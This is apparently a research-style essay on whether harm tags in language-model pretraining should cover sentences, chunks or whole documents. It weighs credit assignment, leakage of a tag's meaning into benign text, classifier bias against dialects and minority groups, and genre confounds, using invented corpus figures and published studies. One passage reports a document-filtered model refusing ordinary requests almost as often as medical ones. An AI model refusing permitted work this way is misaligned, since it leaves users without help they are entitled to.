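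Sabato and Tishby (2011) proved in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* that the number of labelled bags a learner needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the largest bag. Each doubling of the bag size adds a fixed amount to their bound, so going from ten-sentence chunks to 40-sentence documents adds that amount twice, which is much less than a fourfold increase in labels. But each document is four times as long as a chunk, so the learner still has to read at least four times as much text.

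This result is about labelling new bags. Sabato and Tishby point out that a learner can't always infer item labels from bag labels. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative item, every bag is positive, and the learner can't use the bag labels to tell the two kinds of item apart.

The invented corpus avoids that extreme because it has 900 clean documents, which show that advice about brake pads can occur without an insult. But they don't show that a sentence is benign if it occurs only near insults. Suppose "I have reported you to the moderators" appears in some of the toxic threads and in no clean document. The rules "a document is harmful if it contains an insult" and "a document is harmful if it contains an insult or a report to the moderators" then both fit every label. More documents of the same kind would not settle which rule is right, but sentence tags would, because the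 report would be tagged as harmless.

The problem is easier if the items in a bag are statistically independent. Sabato and Tishby cite a 1998 result by Blum and Kalai that learning from such bags is as easy as learning from single items whose labels have errors in only one direction. In the invented corpus, giving every sentence its document's label would correctly label all 100 toxic sentences but mislabel 3,900 of the 39,900 benign ones (9.8%). A learner could average out these errors if they were random, but sentences in a real thread respond to one another, so the errors fall repeatedly on the same kinds of sentence.

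These theorems cover classifiers, so they don't give a learning rate for next-token training. Some evidence suggests that language models can learn from short stretches of text without a label for each one. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase. They also cite research showing that tokens within one training document can vary widely in their influence on a model's output, so a model doesn't have to treat a document as a single block even when one tag covers all of it.

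### What each tag predicts in the invented corpus

With perfect sentence scores, we can calculate the chance that a sentence is toxic given the tag that covers it. Without a tag, the chance is 100 in 40,000, or 0.25%.

| Tags | Toxic, given a harmful tag | Toxic, given a harmless tag | Benign sentences with a harmless tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 100% | 0% | 39,900 |
| Ten-sentence chunk, maximum | 10% | 0% | 39,000 |
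| Document, maximum | 2.5% | 0% | 36,000 |
| Document, mean, cutoff of 0.5 | – | 0.25% | 39,900 |

A harmful document tag makes a toxic sentence ten times as likely as it would be without a tag, and a harmful sentence tag makes it 400 times as likely. But developers use the harmless tag in prompts, and under the maximum rule the chance of toxicity after that tag is zero for all three units. If the labels are perfect and the developer adds a new sentence tag before each sentence, sentence tags therefore don't make the model's harmless output less toxic than chunk or document tags do. Their advantage is that they mark as harmless 3,900 benign sentences that document tags mark as harmful. In a real corpus, these would include calm replies to insults, which a developer may want the model to learn from.

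Missed insults make little difference to this. If the classifier misses 20 of the 100 toxic sentences, 0.050% of the sentences with a harmless sentence tag are toxic, compared with 0.054% of those with a harmless document tag.

The mean rule changes the result. With a cutoff of 0.5, every document gets a harmless tag, so the tag doesn't change the chance of a toxic sentence after it. A model prompted with the tag would still put a toxic sentence in one document in ten. A cutoff of 0.03 would separate the toxic documents, which average 0.04, from the clean ones, which average 0.02. This works only because every benign sentence in the example has the same score.

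Suppose instead that benign scores vary, and the developer tags the 100 documents with the highest averages as harmful. If 60 of them are toxic and 40 are heated but civil arguments, then 40 toxic sentences remain among the 36,000 with a harmless tag. The chance of toxicity after the harmless tag is then 0.11%, less than half the original rate but well above zero. Sentence tags would make the harmless output cleaner, but so would document tags with the maximum rule, because the improvement comes from avoiding the average.

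### How many bits the tags carry

The earlier limit on how much a document tag can help the model predict the text extends to any set of tags. Let H(x) be the average number of bits an ideal model needs to predict a document x, and let H(x | c) be the number it needs when it has the tags c. The average saving is

H(x) − H(x | c) = H(c) − H(c | x) ≤ H(c).

Here H(c) is the entropy of the tags, a measure of how hard they are to guess before seeing the text. The saving can't exceed H(c), and it equals H(c) when the text fully determines the tags, because H(c | x) is then zero.

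A document tag under the maximum rule has an entropy of 0.47 bits, as found earlier. A full set of sentence tags also gives the position of the toxic sentence. One document in ten has such a sentence, and it could be any of 40, so its position adds 0.1 × log₂(40), or 0.53 bits, for a total of 1.00 bits.

| Tags | Average saving per document | Toxic document | Clean document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits |
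| Ten-sentence chunk | 0.67 bits | 5.3 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Sentence | 1.00 bits | 8.6 bits | 0.15 bits |

The whole difference comes from the 100 toxic documents, since all three kinds of tag save the same 0.15 bits on the 900 clean ones. The extra information in sentence tags helps the model predict where insults appear, but the developer doesn't want the model to write insults. The information might still help indirectly, because a model that has learned exactly what the harmful tag marks may be better at avoiding it after the harmless tag. The bound can't show whether this happens.

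In real text, the figure for sentence tags would be lower, because neighbouring sentences tend to have similar labels.

The bound also describes a perfectly trained model, so it can't show how fast a real one learns. If the training loss includes the tags, as in Korbak and colleagues' released code, the tags don't reduce an ideal model's total loss, because predicting the sentence tags adds 1.00 bits per document and seeing them lowers the loss on the text by 1.00 bits. A tag still changes what the model writes when a developer supplies it.

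A high entropy doesn't guarantee a useful tag either. A tag chosen by coin toss has an entropy of one bit but doesn't help predict the text. Prabhumoye and colleagues' exact toxicity scores carried more information than their two fixed values but worked less well.

### A correct label of something else

In the credit-assignment argument, a document tag is a noisy label for each sentence. A defender of document tags could object that the tag is a correct label for the document as a whole. Under the maximum rule, the harmful tag means that the document contains at least one toxic sentence, and with a perfect classifier this is true of every document that gets the tag. A model that learned the tag perfectly would respond to it by writing a document like these, a mostly civil thread with one insult.

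Some harm also appears only when the text is read as a whole. A phone script might tell the caller to ask after a woman's grandson, mention a hospital and then request payment in gift cards. Each sentence could pass a classifier, but together they describe a fraud. When Li and colleagues labelled chatbot responses sentence by sentence, they kept a harmful response only if at least one of its sentences was labelled harmful, and a benign response only if none were. They would not have needed this rule if sentence labels always agreed with the label for the whole response.

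A document label can reduce toxicity without describing harm. Wikipedia's web address did so in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, and the effect was larger in a model trained with web addresses than in one trained without them.

The objection is right about what a document tag means, but it best supports tags from a classifier that scores the whole document at once. Taking the maximum of 40 sentence scores would miss the phone script, because the classifier scores each sentence separately. Even if the tag labels the document correctly, the model still has to learn what tagged documents have in common, which in the invented corpus is one sentence in forty.

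### Rewards for sentences and for whole responses

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, the reinforcement learning study in which rewarding single sentences gave the lowest toxicity, provides the clearest measurement of credit assignment. It compared two ways of computing rewards from Perspective API toxicity scores. One gave a single reward at the end of each response, equal to one minus the response's toxicity score. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score of the text before that sentence minus the score of the text including it.

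The sentence rewards for a response add up to the score of an empty text minus the score of the whole response. The two versions therefore have the same total, apart from a constant and any discounting of later rewards. The main difference is that sentence rewards show where the toxicity score changed.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unchanged | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Reward for the whole response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
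| Reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

In results averaged over three training runs, whole-response rewards lowered toxicity by 32% and sentence rewards by 58%. The researchers measured toxicity by taking the highest score among four responses to each prompt and averaging over all prompts. Sentence rewards also did less damage to fluency, measured by how well a larger GPT-2 model could predict the text. But they take more compute, because the classifier has to score each response several times.

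The gap is striking because the responses were only about two sentences long. It would be much harder to tell which words the tag refers to in a 40-sentence document, but pretraining also provides far more examples to compare. The experiment also used a different training method. Reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to repeat text that scored badly, whereas conditional training makes toxic text more likely after the harmful tag and relies on the contrast with the harmless tag to keep it out of the output. The experiment therefore can't show how much a developer would gain by moving a tag.

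### Marking the lines that matter in code

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) ran a similar comparison on software security. It used 803 pairs collected from GitHub, each containing the same function before and after a security fix. The functions averaged 95 lines, and a fix might change only one.

"Large Language Models for Code: Security Hardening and Adversarial Testing" trained two prefixes for CodeGen, an open code-writing model, and left the model's weights unchanged. One prefix goes in front of a program to get secure code and the other to get vulnerable code. Each is a series of numerical vectors rather than a written tag. A mask marked the tokens to treat as relevant to security. On those tokens, training made the model predict the code better with the matching prefix than with the opposite one. On the rest, it kept the predictions close to those of the original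 model.

The researchers tried masks that covered the whole program, only the changed lines, or only the changed characters. They also tried a mixture that covered the changed characters in the secure version and the changed lines in the vulnerable one. The whole-program mask gave the worst control over security and the mixture gave the best. With the mixture, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3% in the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

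The finest mask, which works on characters, fails when a fix only adds a missing check. The harm in the vulnerable version is then an omission, which has no exact location. No characters in that version change, so the mask leaves the model nothing there to learn from.

Blurred credit may not be the only cause of the whole-program mask's poor result. That mask leaves no unmarked tokens, so it also removes the part of the training that kept predictions close to the original model.

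In all these versions, the prefix stayed at the front and only the training loss changed. This suggests that instead of tagging sentences, a developer could keep one tag at the start of a document and train its effect only on the harmful sentences. This is harder with web text than with code, because an abusive thread rarely comes with a second version with only the abuse removed.

He and Vechev also tested something closer to an ordinary document prefix by fine-tuning the whole model on the same programs with a comment in front, such as "The following code is secure". The comment gave no control over security, and the model lost its ability to write working code. This is weak evidence against document prefixes in pretraining, because the model learned from only about 1,440 programs.

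*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) applied sentence-level supervision during further pretraining of OLMo 1B, an open model. The training mix included Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter, and the paper used a classifier's score for each sentence to sort the text into three levels of toxicity.

### Below the level of the sentence

If smaller units make credit assignment easier, a developer might try to tag single words, but it is hard to decide which ones. Li and colleagues tried two ways of finding the harmful words in a response. They compared the probabilities that an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model assigned to each word, and they separately asked a strong language model to pick the words out. They checked the results by hand and found neither method usable, so they labelled every content word in a harmful sentence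 as harmful, which is in effect labelling by sentence.

People also have trouble identifying the exact words at fault. For a second task in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, annotators marked errors in answers to factual questions. Pairs of annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. This suggests that sentences are a practical unit for human labels, though insults may be easier to locate than factual errors.

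*IF-GUIDE* (2025) avoids human judgement by estimating which training tokens most influence a model's toxicity and penalising those tokens in training. The method still needed some context, because toxicity often spans several words or sentences, and it worked much better when it also penalised the tokens next to each influential one. It also ranked whole documents first, because a document with only a few influential tokens was often irrelevant to toxicity.

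### Deleting tokens or documents

Rathi and Radford offer the largest comparison of fine and coarse units in pretraining, although they deleted medical text instead of tagging it. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest model size, an ordinary model could match the token-filtered model's prediction error on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30. They set each classifier at the threshold with the best F1 score, so the two filters didn't necessarily remove equal amounts of text.

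They also fine-tuned these models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. This suggests that removing smaller units helped the model better distinguish medical questions from ordinary ones.

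Part of this advantage may not carry over to tags. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model learned to separate text it had trained on from text it had not. A tagged model trains on everything, so it can't use that difference.

### Comparisons of tag position

No published experiment appears to train otherwise identical models with harm tags on sentences, chunks and documents. The closest studies move the label but still apply it to the whole document. Fan and colleagues compared labels before and after the text. They also describe 2024 work by Khalifa and colleagues that put labels at the start or end of a document, or repeated them inside it, to trace information to its source. Minder and colleagues trained a version of their model with each moral reflection at the end of its document instead of at a random point inside, and kept everything else the same. These experiments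 test when the model should get a label, but they don't vary how much text the label describes, which credit assignment depends on.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, kept the tag's position fixed and varied how much text they marked. They put a special token before the more hazardous sentences in 5,000 biology documents and continued pretraining existing models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions after the token and to refuse them without it. The developer never supplies the token in deployment, so the models should refuse hazardous questions.

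The researchers measured how much of its accuracy on hazardous questions each model lost, as a share, and what share of its accuracy on ordinary virology questions it kept. They combined the two shares with a harmonic mean, so a perfect score is 1. One of the 14-billion-parameter models scored 0.701 with no sentences marked in pretraining and 0.831 with 40.5% of the biology sentences marked. Compared with marking 40.5%, marking only 25% left the model better at hazardous questions, and marking 86% made it worse at virology. The credit-assignment argument predicts this loss in virology, because at 86% the token covers biology in general, much as a document tag would.

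The best share of sentences to mark differed between the two tests. When the model had to write answers instead of choosing from a list, its score peaked with about 64.5% of sentences marked. In both tests, the best threshold was close to the hazard level of the fine-tuning questions. The token seems to work best when it marks the same kind of content in pretraining and fine-tuning, which is a separate benefit from marking as little text as possible.

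The labels were rough. Lee and colleagues scored sentences by their similarity to two sets of keywords. In one passage they print, the only marked sentence is a plain statement about which immune cells control a viral infection. They added the tokens to models that already knew the biology and have not tested marking from the start of pretraining.

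## How a tag's meaning spreads to benign text nearby

Faulty credit assignment matters most for the benign text around harmful text, which developers want the model to keep writing. To measure this leakage, we need a definition that separates it from correct learning.

Take a benign sentence s, the words h before it, and a tag that is in the model's context because of some other text. Keep all the words the same and change only the tag. The log-probability of the sentence then shifts by

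shift = log₂ p(s | h, harmful tag) − log₂ p(s | h, harmless tag).

Part of this shift may be correct, because some benign sentences are more common near abuse. That part is real dependence, the shift a perfectly trained model would show if the classifier had made no mistakes. Leakage is the shift that remains after subtracting real dependence.

The meaning of a harmful tag can leak into benign text in two ways. If a benign sentence is inside a larger unit tagged harmful, the model trains on it as an example of what follows that tag. Even if the sentence has its own harmless tag, an earlier harmful tag can still be in the context when the model predicts it.

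| Placement | Labelling route | Context route |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence tags | Closed | Open |
| Chunk tags, one chunk per window | Open | Closed |
| Document prefix | Open | Closed |
| Scattered tags | Open | Open |

Document and chunk tags avoid spreading their meaning through context only if each context window has a single tag. If a developer packs two tagged documents into one window without an attention mask to separate them, the first document's tag is in the second document's context. With scattered tags, safe text has no tag, so the comparison is between text with a tag and text without one.

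### Telling leakage from real dependence

An apology or an angry reply is more likely after an insult, and a model that learns this is correct. With sentence tags, changing the insult's tag while keeping its words the same excludes this effect from the measurement. If the classifier scored the insult alone, the tag adds no information to the words, so a perfect model would ignore it when predicting later sentences. Any change in those predictions when the tag changes is therefore leakage.

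A document tag's effect on benign text depends on whether the insult has appeared yet. Before the insult, a harmful tag correctly indicates that one is probably coming, so it should make a tense opening more likely. Once the insult is in the context, the label is already determined under the maximum rule, so the tag should have no further effect.

One calm reply in the cycling thread, "Sandpaper worked for me," has no particular connection with abuse. If the model gives this reply a much lower probability when the document is tagged harmful, it has learned too broad a meaning for the tag. With sentence tags, the reply has its own harmless tag, but the insult's harmful tag comes just before it. The model might learn to expect hostility in the reply from that earlier tag, when it should learn this only from the insult's words.

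"That was uncalled for" is a different case because clean threads rarely need such a reply, so a harmless document tag correctly makes the model less likely to write it. A developer may still want the model to object to abuse, but more training would not help, because the model has already learned the labels correctly. Sentence tags would help, because the objection itself would be tagged harmless.

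A rebuttal that quotes a slur is a harder case. Suppose one reads "Calling her that proves nothing", with the slur in place of "that". A classifier that scores single sentences may well flag it. This is a labelling error rather than leakage, because the tag comes from the rebuttal's own words. Leakage occurs when the false tag affects the text around the rebuttal. Under the maximum rule, one quotation puts a harmful tag on the whole thread, while with sentence tags the false tag only stays in the context of the next reply. A classifier that takes the whole thread as input could detect the quotation and avoid both the labelling error and the leakage.

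### Swapping the tag

The definition suggests an experiment:

1. Choose a benign sentence and put neutral filler text between it and the tag.
2. Record the sentence's log-probability with the harmful tag.
3. Replace the tag with the harmless one and record it again.
4. Repeat with more filler, then with many other sentences.

The numbers below are invented. They show how the results might look for the sentence "Let's keep this about the brakes" under a document tag.

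| Tokens from tag to sentence | Log-probability, harmless tag | Log-probability, harmful tag | Shift | Likelihood after harmful tag, relative to harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −24.0 bits | −22.4 bits | 1.6 bits | 3.0 times |
| 100 | −22.0 bits | −21.6 bits | 0.4 bits | 1.3 times |
| 1,000 | −21.2 bits | −21.1 bits | 0.1 bits | 1.07 times |

The positive shift means the harmless tag makes this benign sentence less likely than the harmful tag does. The developer could check a sample of threads by hand to find out how much of that shift is justified. If such sentences are 1.5 times as common near the start of abusive threads as near the start of clean ones, real dependence accounts for log₂(1.5), or 0.6 bits, leaving 1.0 bit of leakage at ten tokens. The sentence's probability under the harmless tag, relative to its probability under the harmful tag, is then half what the data justify.

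For sentence tags, the developer would change the earlier tag and leave the sentence's own harmless tag in place. Putting a harmful tag before a plainly civil sentence could disrupt the model's predictions simply because that combination was rare in training. Deleting the earlier tag is a useful second test if the training text contained some untagged sentences.

Some methods for controlling text already compute a similar quantity. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one family that subtracts a token's log-probability without a control prefix from its log-probability with one, then multiplies the difference to strengthen the prefix's effect. Another family builds a classifier from the probabilities under two opposing prefixes, much as Keskar and colleagues did with their source codes. In that classifier, a shift of 1.6 bits from one benign sentence would triple the odds of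 the harmful label.

The experiment should report totals for whole sentences, because an average over a long document can hide a large effect. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) proved that a filter that accepts at least a share ε of a model's outputs can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. If the filter may reject 99% of outputs, the limit for a 1,000-token document is 0.0046, compared with their model's ordinary loss of 2.40. Even a filter that blocked every text about female actors could therefore barely change the average.

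Average loss was also uninformative in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. Models trained with and without labels differed by at most 0.0005 in next-token loss at each of five positions, but they differed in how well they inferred a text's hidden properties from short prompts.

### How a prefix fades with length

No published study appears to have run the tag swap on harm tags, but several have measured how the influence of other prefixes declines. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to how a transformer divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens in its context. If every token got an equal share, a one-token tag would get 1% of the attention in a 100-token context and 0.05% in a 2,000-token one. Attention in real models is uneven, but the measured decline in attention to control prefixes followed roughly this pattern.

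Control over the output also declined. Yang and colleagues split the output of one prefix method into halves and measured how often each half matched the requested sentiment or topic.

| Attribute and output length | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 256 tokens | 94.33% | 91.83% |
| Sentiment, 512 tokens | 92.47% | 74.93% |
| Topic, 256 tokens | 93.45% | 86.05% |
| Topic, 512 tokens | 88.23% | 74.90% |

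These figures come from text that the model wrote itself, so an early lapse could lead to later ones. The tag swap avoids this by keeping the words fixed. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, did the same with ordinary prompts, putting two different prompts before the same human-written continuation and measuring the difference between the model's internal activations at each point. The difference shrank roughly as t⁻ᵅ, where t is the distance from the prompt. Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones.

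At those rates, moving from 10 to 1,000 tokens after a prompt reduces its trace by a factor of about 13 to 25, compared with 16 for the invented shifts above. But Xiang measured activations rather than output probabilities, and the prompts were ordinary sentences, whereas a harm tag recurs throughout training with a consistent meaning. The paper is also a new preprint by a single researcher. It cites a 2026 study by Marklová and colleagues that is closer to the tag swap. They rescored fixed text under different prompts and found that the prompt's effect on the output probabilities also faded.

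The effect of a document prefix may not fade fully with distance. Trained models often give a great deal of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and a document's harm tag is often its first token. Xiang notes that if two prompts start with different tokens, the difference this causes need not shrink with length, and in some tests put a common token before both prompts to remove it. A developer could likewise put an ordinary start-of-text token before the tag.

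Distance in tokens may also be too simple a measure for conversations. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked how much attention one part of LLaMA2-7B gave to its opening instructions over 12 conversations. Attention fell sharply between turns and stayed roughly level within each turn. If harm tags behave similarly, a tag might affect the rest of its forum post much more than the next reply.

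Fading limits leakage from a document tag, but it also weakens the harmless tag in a long answer. Yang and colleagues counter fading by adding a bonus to the prefix's attention that grows with the length of the text. With a one-token tag, a 2,000-token context and a moderate scaling parameter of 0.5, the bonus would raise the tag's share under equal attention from 0.05% to about 2.2%. This would strengthen everything the model connects with the tag, including its leaked meanings. Xiang found that a similar bonus made models follow instructions better but also repeat the instructions in their output.

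### Dialect and mentions of minority groups

Classifier errors put some communities at greater risk of leakage. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. The review also describes how a classifier may treat words such as "gay" as signs of abuse if they appear mostly in abusive training examples.

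Language models can inherit these errors. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 medium and measured how well it then predicted non-toxic tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority groups. Stronger settings of another method, GeDi, widened the gap between dialects. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English, and GeDi's strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400.

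Xu and colleagues blamed the bias on the labelled data that all four methods used. They predicted the same bias in models trained with control codes, such as the one by Keskar and colleagues, but did not test any.

Welbl and colleagues' results say more about document tags, because they used Perspective API to remove whole web documents before training a 1.4-billion-parameter model. By the Bayes' rule argument, a perfect model prompted with a harmless document tag would write as if someone had filtered its corpus in this way. Filtering raised the loss on all the groups' texts they tested, but most on texts about or by marginalised groups:

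- The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it was worse on the sentences about women.
- It had predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group tested. Filtering raised the loss on that text the most.
- Its loss was already higher on tweets in African American English than on those in White-Aligned English, at 5.53 against 4.77. Filtering widened the gap.

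The bias also distorted the evaluation. In the model with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters judged far fewer of the highest-scoring outputs to be toxic than the scores implied.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The filters reduced harmful content but made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in the data.

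A larger tagging unit increases the effect. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign sentences in one dialect and 2% in another, with independent errors. The table shows how many entirely benign units would get a harmful tag under the maximum rule.

| Tagging unit | First dialect | Second dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Ten-sentence chunk | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 points |
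| 40-sentence document | 33.1% | 55.4% | 22.3 points |

The ratio between the dialects falls slightly, from 2 to 1.7, but the share of benign text affected becomes much larger. The larger unit also changes what the model might avoid. If a classifier flags one sentence in text from a gay support group because it contains the word "gay", a sentence tag covers only that sentence, while a document tag also covers the surrounding advice about flats and doctors. A model prompted with the harmless tag may then write less about anything the group discusses.

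Clustered errors would again lower the larger figures, and scoring whole documents directly would avoid the growth but not necessarily the bias.

### Benign text in filtered medical documents

Rathi and Radford provide the closest measurement of how a broad label affects benign text near its target. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but their token labels marked only half the tokens in those documents as medical. If those documents were of average length, filtering them out would discard non-medical text equal to about 9% of the corpus.

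The document filter also missed medical text in documents that were not mainly about medicine. Many documents contained a little of it, since only about 23% had no medical tokens.

As described earlier, document filtering hurt text prediction in biology more than token filtering did, but this difference did not appear on exam questions. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with either filter scored about equally on biology and the other subjects the researchers wanted to keep. Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly, so filtering individual tokens did not fully protect a subject closely related to the filtered content.

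A filter removes the benign text inside a marked unit, so the model learns nothing from it. A model trained with tags still learns from that text, but sees it after a harmful tag. The model may therefore keep the knowledge but be less able to use it when the prompt contains the harmless tag. The losses Rathi and Radford report from filtering are probably closer to a worst case for tagging than to an estimate of its effect.

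One of their comparisons bears on the context route. They trained one model with medical tokens removed and another with those tokens left in the context but not used as prediction targets. The first needed about four times as much finetuning on medical text as the second to catch up with an unfiltered model. Harmful text in the context can thus influence a model even when the model isn't trained to predict it, though this result concerns the words themselves and not a tag.

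Labelling whole documents may do less damage than it seems. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers after giving every token the label of its document. These classifiers were only slightly worse at recognising medical tokens than ones trained with token-level labels. A learner can evidently recover much of the distinction between tokens from document labels, at least when about half the text in a marked document deserves the label. The result may not carry over to a document with one insult in 40 sentences, where the signal is much weaker, or from small classifiers to language model pretraining.

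### Closing tags and limits on earlier tags

A closing tag would mark where a label stops applying. *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a LessWrong post, describes putting pairs of opening and closing tags around good and bad text. To generate text, the developer starts with the opening good tag and blocks the model from generating the closing good tag or an opening bad tag. The post reports no experiments of its own and attributes the paired tags to Korbak and colleagues, but they only put a token before each sentence.

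If the developer put one pair of tags around each run of sentences with the same label, the invented corpus would need about 2,390 tag tokens instead of 40,000. A clean document would have one pair, and most toxic documents would have three. The labels would be as precise as with sentence tags, and the model would also be trained to write long harmless passages after a single tag. This would address the main weakness of sentence tags in use.

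Closing tags would not by themselves stop a harmful tag from affecting later text, because the tag stays in the context. The model would have to learn that the closing tag cancels it. The post also proposes monitoring the probability of the banned tags during generation as a warning of bad behaviour. A rise in that probability during a calm reply to an insult could also reveal that the tag's meaning has spread to benign text.

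*Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* (2023) gives each sentence its own control code. A developer can limit the influence of earlier codes to a window around the current sentence, or discount them so that the current code has the most influence. For harm tags, the developer could go further and hide earlier tags with an attention mask while leaving the tagged sentences visible.

Even with a mask, a tag could affect later words indirectly, because the model's activations for the words in the tagged sentence may carry information from the tag, and later words can draw on those activations. Xiang calls this relay, and found that training suppresses it early, after about a billion tokens. Training might not suppress it when the tag helps the model predict the text, so masking would need its own tag-swap test.

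### Leaving some text untagged

Leaving text with middling classifier scores untagged, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did, keeps doubtful text from getting a harmful tag. This reduces leakage from false alarms, but it can make the text with the harmless tag less representative. Suppose 10% of benign sentences are in a dialect that the classifier scores too high. If 30% of the dialect sentences and 50% of the others score low enough for the harmless tag, the dialect makes up 6.25% of the benign text with that tag. If a single, looser cutoff gave the tag to 98% of the dialect sentences and 99% of the others, the dialect would make up 9.9%.

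The developer could restore each dialect's share by setting a separate harmless cutoff for it, but this requires a reliable way to identify dialects. Better labels would fix the cause of the problem.

Omitting tags at random leaves the labelling route open, because the remaining harmful tags still precede the same mixture of harmful and benign sentences. It could weaken the context route, because the model would often have to predict a reply to an insult from the words alone. Korbak and colleagues left only 1% of sentences untagged, which is probably too few to have much effect. A higher rate would leave fewer training examples for the harmless tag.

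The plain-text final stage in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* teaches a model to work without labels but gives it no practice at ignoring an earlier label that is still in the context. The study also left the label tokens out of the training loss, because predicting them slightly hurt performance in early trials. Leaving sentence tags out of the loss would stop the model from learning to predict a second harmful tag after the first. It would also rule out the monitoring proposed for closing tags, which only works if the model can predict them.

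## Whether the model learns harmful wording or a kind of document

Even with perfect labels, a model can learn to associate the harmful tag with abusive wording or with the kinds of document where such wording is common. For example, people insult each other far more often in forum threads than in research grant records. A low toxicity score after the harmless tag doesn't show which association the model has learned.

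Suppose a developer prompts the model with only the harmless tag and lets it write. If the model has learned to associate the tags with wording, it should write as many forum threads as it would without the tag, on the same subjects, but with fewer insults. If it has learned to associate them with kinds of document, it should write fewer forum threads and more of something else, such as encyclopedia articles, and the remaining threads should be as abusive as those it writes without the tag.

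The sum that Castillo and colleagues use for hidden labels can separate the two effects. With g for the genre and c for the harm tag, the model's prediction of the next token is a sum over genres:

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, c) = Σ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, g, c) × p(g | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, c).

The tag can change which words the model predicts within a genre (the first factor) or its estimate of the genre (the second). Once the text makes the genre clear, the tag can't change the second factor much, so any remaining effect must come from wording. A perfectly trained model would weight both factors as the data justify, but a real model may rely too much on genre.

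### Why a document prefix favours genre

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 documents in the invented corpus are forum threads and the other 800 are articles. If 80 of the 100 toxic documents are threads, then 40% of threads and 2.5% of articles contain an insult. Real sources can differ even more, as they did in Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus.

A harmful document tag raises the chance that the document is a thread from 20% to 80%. On a toxic thread, the tag reduces total prediction loss by 3.3 bits, as calculated earlier. If the opening lines reveal the genre, log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits of that reduction come from those lines and only 1.3 bits from the insult. Thread openings are also more alike than insults, which can appear anywhere and take many forms. Next-token training should therefore teach the tag's link with genre sooner than its link with insults, though this prediction is untested.

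Sentence tags are less likely to teach the model genre. By the time a harmful tag appears, the preceding text has usually shown that the document is a thread, so the tag can help predict only the words of its own sentence. Harmless sentence tags are also common in toxic threads, because 39 of the 40 sentences are civil. The table shows how much of the harmless-tagged text comes from threads, assuming perfect labels and the maximum rule.

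| Tagging unit | Share of harmless text from threads |
|---|---|
| No tags (all text) | 20% |
| Sentence | 19.8% |
| Ten-sentence chunk | 18.5% |
| Document | 13.3% |

A perfect model prompted with the harmless document tag would write a third fewer threads, and none with an insult. A model that had learned only genre would also write a third fewer threads, but it would keep the usual rate of insults in each genre. Insults would appear in 13.3% × 40% + 86.7% × 2.5%, or 7.5%, of its documents, compared with 10% without a tag. Learning only genre reduces insults little in this example because most threads are clean and still get the harmless tag. With a much stricter cutoff, such as the cleanest 5% of sentences in Korbak and colleagues' experiment, few threads might qualify, and the shift in genre could be much larger.

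### Topical and toxic pages

Genre also differs from subject. A hospital leaflet and a forum that encourages self-harm can both be about self-harm but have different purposes. *Towards Safer Pretraining* sorts web pages on this basis. A toxic page promotes or enables harm. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, as news reports, academic studies and medical advice do. A safe page is unrelated to all five kinds of harm the paper covers: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-inflicted harm.

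OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, a raw archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered corpora.

| Corpus | Toxic, any harm | Topical, any harm | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

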